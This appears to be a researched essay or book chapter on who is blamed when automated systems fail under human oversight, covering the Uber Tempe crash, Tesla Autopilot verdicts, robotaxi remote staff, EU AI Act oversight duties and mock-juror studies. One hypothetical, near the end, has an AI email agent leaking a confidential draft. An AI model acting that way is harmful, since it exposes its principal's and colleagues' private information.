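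The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It had been in control for 19 minutes. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
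|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
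| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the driver at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

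Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of something moving steadily across the road. It kept predicting that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

Uber's braking rules added to the danger. They limited automatic braking to about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second, in case the hazard was not real or the driver took over. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after that second, the car would not brake hard even to soften the impact. The driver heard no warning when the suppression began, and the only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

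Vasquez could still have prevented the death by watching the road. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. Investigators who visited at the same hour found that the streetlights lit the crossing well enough, although the street looked very dark in the dashboard video.

The cabin video shows Vasquez looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout.

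She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it. Her lawyers later said she was reading a staff messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). Streaming records cannot show whether someone is watching or only listening, and the phone was outside the camera's view. But Uber banned phone use at the wheel, so she was breaking a rule she knew whether she was watching the show or reading messages. If she was reading work messages, Uber would bear more of the blame for the distraction. No court decided which she was doing.

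### What Uber had decided

Vasquez was the last safeguard partly because Uber had removed or weakened the others:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands.
- It suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the driver instead.
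- It left pedestrians crossing mid-block out of the software's predictions, although it trained its safety drivers to expect them.
- In autumn 2017 it removed the second employee, who had sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events. The driver now did this on a tablet, and Uber could run more cars.
- It rarely reviewed the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash.
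- It had no safety division, and its head of operations served as safety manager without experience in the field.

A second employee in the car might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have made it harder for the driver to stream a show for the whole trip. Fortune (2019) notes that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, kept two people in its cars.

Volvo's simulations suggest that its factory system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British testing organization got similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

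Uber also had evidence that safety drivers were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban, mostly through checks that followed a report of misconduct. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, much like the hospitals that responded to repeated errors with more training. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber had restored the second employee, installed cameras that detected when a driver looked away, and made Volvo's braking work alongside its own. It made these changes in nine months, so the earlier arrangement was not technically necessary.

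### One prosecution

The authorities treated Vasquez and Uber very differently:

| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation, November 2019 | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her | Contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and no adequate measures against inattention |
| Decision on charges | Negligent homicide, 2020 | None, March 2019 |
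| Result | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years of supervised probation, July 2023 | Settlement with Herzberg's family |

The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. The median she crossed from had brick paving that looked like a footpath, though signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks, but the official causes do not include the paving.

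The ranking is hard to reconcile with the investigators' reasoning. They called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. If the lapse was typical, they could reasonably have included Uber in the probable cause, although streaming a show is worse than letting one's mind wander. One board member, Bruce Landsberg, applied the same term to Uber's managers, who had stopped assigning a second employee to each car when the tests seemed to be going well.

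The decision not to charge Uber came eight months before the safety report. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, although Arizona law allows prosecutors to charge companies. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Uber settled with the family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019), and no civil jury compared the company's fault with Vasquez's.

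According to Shepardson, prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020. At her sentencing, her lawyer argued that, with nobody beside her, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

Both were largely right. Vasquez had control, since she would probably have saved Herzberg by looking up a few seconds earlier, and she knew that the car was a prototype and that phones were forbidden. She had no authority over the braking software or the staffing. Censure was fair, and probation was a fairly mild sentence for a death. But the blame was badly divided, because Uber had the authority and much of the knowledge and still escaped prosecution.

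### Drivers using Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Its users have much the same task as Vasquez, but they are customers, with no employer to train or supervise them.

On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash.

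Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Newsday reports that this was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. A driver has a strong duty to notice a red light at the end of a freeway, and Riad could have braked at any time. But the criminal case concerned only his guilt. Whether Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working there was a matter for the civil courts, where the victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla.

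Drivers had usually fared badly in civil cases too. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla's strategy was to blame the driver, and the company won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The next case to reach a jury was harder for Tesla because the victims were bystanders.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

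Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety and had let it operate on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation, so the percentages determined the first part of Tesla's bill. The shares below are those that Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives:

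| Award | Full amount | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million (33 per cent) |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million (33 per cent) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

The jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone, for its own conduct. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the plaintiffs. The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so someone who knows only that the jury found McGee two-thirds responsible would badly underestimate how harshly it judged Tesla.

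Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside or at least reduce it. It argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times a defendant's share of compensatory damages, or about $128 million in this case, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that share. It also asked the judge to cut total compensatory damages from $129 million to at most $69 million. If the judge had granted all the reductions, Tesla would have owed about $46 million.

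In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

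In the appeal, business groups argued that the award could stifle new products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The attorneys general of the three states also asked the court to void the verdict or cut the punitive damages (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). A Florida senator had proposed a law to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems, but his bill stalled in March.

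The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict could still change on appeal.

The division of fault seems reasonable. McGee chose to look for his phone in a fast-moving car, but Tesla could restrict where Autopilot worked and how long a driver could ignore the road. Tesla also had far more information than McGee about how customers used Autopilot.

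### How people divide blame between driver and car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people generally divide blame between human and machine drivers. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who normally controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

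In some versions, the primary driver was about to avoid the pedestrian, but the secondary driver wrongly intervened. Participants then put most of the blame on whoever had made the mistake, human or machine. In other versions, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, as happened in Tempe. When one of these drivers was human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty systems, and suggested that national safety rules might be necessary.

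A Dutch study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), provides more direct evidence. They asked people to judge drivers who had to take over suddenly when the automation failed. Participants recognized that automation had made the drivers less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them more than the car or its manufacturer. Telling jurors about the research on attention may therefore not be enough to change their verdict.

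Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in comparable situations. Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did.

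These findings are compatible with the first two studies. People may be intolerant of a machine that causes a crash by itself, but may blame a human who could have intervened. If so, adding a human supervisor could shift blame away from the manufacturer even if the supervisor does little to make the car safer.

The experiments are limited in an important way because participants read short descriptions and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. The jurors in the Benavides case heard weeks of evidence. They blamed the driver more than Tesla, as Awad and colleagues would predict, but the punitive damages they awarded were not an under-reaction to Tesla's part in the crash.

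### Moving liability off the human

A legislature can settle some of these questions before a crash happens. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person who sits in a position to drive while an approved self-driving feature controls the car. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

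Responsibility passes to an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer, which must ensure that the car continues to meet the conditions of its approval. Regulators can fine this company or suspend the approval. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information, and the penalty is heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, injured people can claim from the car's insurer without proving negligence, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

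The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The car can issue a transition demand, a request to take over within a set time. The immunity ends when that time runs out, whether or not the person has responded. The studies of takeover times are relevant because a short deadline could put the blame back on someone who was not ready to drive.

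The Act would not have protected Vasquez, McGee or Riad. Its protection covers only vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves safely without a human watching the road. Uber's car was a prototype, and Autopilot requires constant supervision. But the Act addresses one of the complaints against Tesla by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

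This approach is sound in principle because it ties liability to the party with the authority to change the system. But it does not protect the drivers most likely to be blamed for a machine's mistakes. Manufacturers may also have a reason to keep calling a capable system "driver assistance", because the customer then remains legally responsible. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will apply it.

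### Robotaxi monitors and remote staff

Employees often supervise a robotaxi even when nobody is in the driver's seat. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Other staff could drive it remotely if it got stuck.

Tesla's crash reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reportedly describe two low-speed crashes in which a remote worker was driving. One car hit a metal fence in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade in January 2026. Tesla had at first withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so the public could not tell whether the software, the monitor or a remote worker had made the mistake.

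Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, uses remote workers to answer queries from its cars, not to drive them. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its warning signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows how a remote worker can make the last visible mistake in a sequence that started with the software.

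Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The problem had started before this worker's answer, so regulators had good reason to treat it as the company's.

Traffic law has been slower to specify who is responsible. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the manufacturer instead.

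Removing the human driver does not guarantee that a company will be held responsible for how its car drives. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the report, not for how the car drove.

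Remote workers could also become easier to blame as companies rely on them more, because each wrong answer to a car's request for help is recorded. The employer sets the time allowed for each answer, the video quality and the number of cars each person handles, but an investigator has to request records of those choices separately.

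## How rules and contracts place responsibility on AI overseers

An AI overseer is a person assigned to monitor, approve or override an AI system's outputs or actions. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's warning signals were off was doing this job, and recruiters, doctors and lawyers now do similar work. Before anything goes wrong, laws, contracts and professional rules already determine much of what overseers will be held responsible for.

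### Three forms of oversight

| Form | What the overseer sees | Time available | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | One recommendation or proposed action, perhaps with a score or a short explanation | Seconds to hours, depending on the caseload | That output, before it takes effect |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A live display, alarms or a stream of actions | Often only seconds after a problem appears | An action under way, or the whole system |
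| Reviewing afterwards | Logs, complaints and results from many cases | Days or weeks | Future use, but not harm already done |

Different forms of oversight catch different problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy across many cases. The radiologist could easily miss that decline because each wrong report looks like an isolated mistake.

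How carefully a person can review an AI agent's proposals before approving them also depends on the workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who reviews 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. As with a robotaxi's remote workers, each decision leaves a record that makes the approver easy to blame.

AI agents make all three forms harder because they carry out long tasks in many small steps. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that some harms become visible only in the pattern of its past actions. They propose that the overseer also set the agent's rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask.

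### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the best-known legal rules on oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

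- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement.

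The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend a system it has reason to think poses a serious risk, and normally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

On paper, these rules cover much of the control, knowledge and authority that overseers need before they can fairly be blamed. But the only authority Article 14 specifies is the power to reject an output or stop the machine. Neither article gives overseers a say over the design, the staffing or the number of cases, or sets a minimum time for each decision.

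The rules also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the new date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. Some overseers at private companies may therefore never benefit from Article 26.

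A more general duty to promote staff's understanding of AI already applies, but the Digital Omnibus on AI weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that employers previously had to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a sufficient level of understanding. Employers must now take measures to support that understanding, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

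### Who pays for a breach

The Act puts these duties on organizations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. An employed overseer is neither a provider nor a deployer, so these fines do not apply to them. But a self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic system could be both its deployer and its overseer.

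The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue for compensation, but withdrew it in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that no successor is planned. A revised product liability law, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, will let people claim for injuries from defective software without proving negligence. Claims against the organization that used the software still depend mostly on national law.

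### Whether an employer could still punish the overseer

Suppose a recruitment agency uses an AI system to reject job applicants and has one recruiter check 300 rejections a day. She approves nearly all of them. A year later it emerges that the system has been rejecting qualified older applicants, and the agency dismisses her for careless checking.

If Article 26 applied, the agency might have to pay a fine for not giving the recruiter enough support. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would prevent her dismissal. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives, whereas the AI Act gives overseers no comparable immunity. The recruiter could argue before an employment court that the agency had given her an impossible job, and a breach of Article 26 would be useful evidence. But she would have to bring the case herself, after losing her income.

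The agency might also try to recover its losses from her. In a 1957 English case, *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage*, a lorry driver negligently reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurers compensated the father, then sued the son in the employer's name and won. British insurers later agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. German courts protect employees more directly. They generally excuse slight negligence, divide the loss for ordinary negligence and make the employee pay in full only for more serious fault. The AI Act allows countries to keep or introduce laws more favourable to workers, so the recruiter's position would depend greatly on where she worked.

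The provider's instructions could become the standard for judging an overseer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that how closely a person followed those instructions will matter if the system causes harm. For remote identification systems, the EU AI Act requires logs to identify the people who verified each match, but not the managers who set their workload.

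### Vendor terms and professional duties

AI companies also pass responsibility to users by contract. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe required them to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The terms limited OpenAI's liability on a claim to $100 or the user's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever was greater.

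Such a clause binds the customer, not its employees, but the customer can extend the duty to them through a workplace policy that requires staff to verify everything an AI system produces. If staff have no time to do so, the policy does little to prevent errors, but it ensures that an employee has broken a rule when one gets through.

Negligence law and professional rules already apply to human overseers of AI, so *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* exaggerates when it argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether an overseer is a real safeguard. Courts have enforced these laws and rules most visibly against lawyers who cited cases that an AI system had invented.

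In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief without checking whether the cases it cited existed, which several did not. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side questioned them.

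An Alabama judge was stricter in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). One lawyer had added invented citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions had not checked the citations. The judge reprimanded all three (including the manager who led the practice group), removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

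These lawyers were not scapegoats. They had a clear duty to look up the cases they cited, they could have done so in minutes, and nobody could have made them file the motions unchecked. The recruiter would have much less control, because an unfair rejection may look reasonable on its own. The lawyers' own cases are therefore a poor precedent for overseers who cannot easily check the machine's answer.

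Professional bodies have divided the responsibility more broadly. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task, and told managers to set clear policies and supervise lawyers' use of AI. The same year, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical regulators, said that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, a position that is harder to justify if the hospital made the choice.

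### The case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggested people could not do what the policies expected, such as reliably spotting the algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies made it seem that someone was in control, which let governments adopt flawed or controversial systems without fixing them and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those systems caused.

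In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret commercial algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. Judges had to receive a written warning about the algorithm's limits and could not treat its score as decisive. They were supposed to correct for its faults without knowing how it had weighed the defendant's answers.

Later evidence supports part of Green's first claim. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. Oversight can therefore help, especially where the overseer has knowledge that the AI lacks.

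Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would put the burden on the people with authority over the system, but it would be slow, and it suits government agencies better than private firms.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticized lawmakers for requiring human involvement in automated decisions without deciding what the human should do. They listed nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, slowing the process down and being someone to hold liable. These roles can conflict. For example, an agency may want its recruiter to process cases quickly, while rejected applicants want her to slow down. If nobody chooses between these aims, almost any harm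 can look like a failure to do her job. The paper recommended that lawmakers state the human's role and regulate the person and the machine as one system.

Article 14 partly meets this criticism, since it says oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim is still too broad for a recruiter to know which errors she should catch. Employers may not specify those errors either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight.

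### What makes an overseer responsible

Baum and colleagues distinguish between having to answer for a harm and deserving blame for it. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her email. If the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, she owes the affected colleague an explanation but is not to blame. If she never told the agent to protect such drafts, or never read its logs, she may be at fault. If she gave clear instructions and the system could not follow them, the provider has to answer for the leak. More than one party may have to answer in full for the same harm.

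The distinction is useful, but it fits someone who chose the agent and can rewrite its rules, unlike the recruiter. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may restrict what an overseer can decide, and they leave aside shared oversight. An employer's demand for an explanation is also often the first step towards discipline, so having to answer may soon lead to blame.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further in the overseer's defence. It treats a reviewer who lacked the information or authority to prevent a failure as a moral crumple zone, and the reviewer's mistaken approvals as evidence that the organization designed the oversight badly. Under data protection law, the organization stays accountable whatever the reviewer approves. The book acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's reviewer and its principal, the party it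 acts for. Its view is right for a reviewer who could not have caught the error, but too generous to one who approved everything without looking.

*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, notes that restricting overseers' choices can make flights safer but weakens the link between their actions and a crash. In extreme cases, this makes them scapegoats. Longo's review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), similarly warns that operators may remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt.

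### When naming an overseer is fair

Longo nevertheless wants organizations to assign responsibility explicitly, because otherwise blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the system. This is the best reply to Green. If nobody is assigned to watch a machine, everyone can assume that someone else is doing it, as three men did with the doors of the Herald of Free Enterprise. An injured person can also question a named overseer, who may be able to reveal what managers knew.

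An overseer who has grounds for doubting a machine and is willing to act on them can prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He later said that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook. This one success doesn't show how often people catch a machine's errors.

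It is fair to hold a named overseer responsible only if several conditions are met:

- The overseer can check the output against other evidence.
- The caseload leaves enough time for that check.
- They can stop the system without permission, and a reasonable false alarm does not count against them.
- Their training includes examples of how the system fails.
- A written description states which errors they have to catch and who handles the rest.
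- They can report an unworkable task, and the employer keeps the report.
- Any inquiry into a failure also examines the provider and the managers who arranged the oversight.

Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet deploy an agent in high-risk work if people cannot oversee it properly. An employer can test in advance whether they can by planting known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If most trained overseers miss the planted errors, the employer knows that its safeguard does not work, so it cannot fairly blame the next person who misses a real one.

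## Who has been blamed when AI systems under human oversight failed

An employer can measure how often its overseers catch errors by planting known ones, but this doesn't show whom people will blame when a real error gets through. Researchers have studied blame using hypothetical cases, and a few public failures in 2025 and 2026 show how some organizations handled it in practice.

### How responsible overseers feel

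In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues showed 274 people ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into trouble, for example in bad weather. For each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions available to some participants and restricted others to four, two or one by greying out unsafe options. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

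Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash, and felt they had contributed less to it, than those with two, four or six. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference. The restrictions also did not significantly change how responsible participants thought the system's developer was. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

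The participants who lost their choice therefore felt less responsible but did not hold the developer more responsible. The researchers did not ask about the company that used the drone, which would normally decide how much freedom its overseers have.

The one-action group also made the best decisions, while people with two actions did no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", such as a second option that does nothing for safety but that an employer might leave in place to make its staff feel responsible.

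These results concern how people judged themselves. A manager or a court could still blame an overseer who had only one button to press.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a radiologist misses a diagnosis, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether they told participants how often the AI was wrong.

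These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33 per cent |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 per cent |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Some extra blame for overruling a correct alert is fair, because the alert made the radiologist more aware of the danger. How much depends on how often the system raises false alarms, since a radiologist who has seen many has better reason to dismiss the next alert. Bernstein suspects that many people think AI gets everything right, and found that people became more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rates.

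Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when he or she had read the scan only once, after the alert. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Hospitals can choose which procedure their radiologists follow, so a decision by managers could change how much a doctor is blamed for the same mistake.

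Doctors may also lose some protection by overruling an AI system in favour of standard treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The participants, who were American and German adults and 248 German physicians, rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

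The Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who chose the standard dose on the AI's advice and 5.03 to one who chose it against the AI's advice. The gap was similar among German lay participants but not statistically significant among German physicians. All three groups gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of a standard dose. Even those ratings were above the middle of the scale, so disagreeing with the AI did not make the doctor seem plainly unreasonable.

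Hospitals use human oversight partly to catch the AI's mistakes, but these results give doctors a reason to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, warns that radiologists may order unnecessary follow-up tests because they are afraid to contradict an alert.

### Dividing blame between a person and an AI system

Participants in the radiology experiments were asked only about the doctor. Other researchers have let participants divide responsibility between a person and a machine, and their results seem to conflict.

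In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read that a bank's two-member lending team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The description left unclear which member had caused it. One member was always human, and the other was either a second person or an AI system. Participants rated how responsible the first person was on a scale from 0 to 100.

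The employee received 7 to 14 more points when their teammate was an AI system. In the comparison with the largest gap, the average rose from 51 to 66. The effect also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame. The researchers attribute it to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person. They did not register their plans in advance, and their scenarios left out the facts that a real inquiry would try to establish. But after many real failures, those facts are also unclear at first, when employers and reporters start naming culprits.

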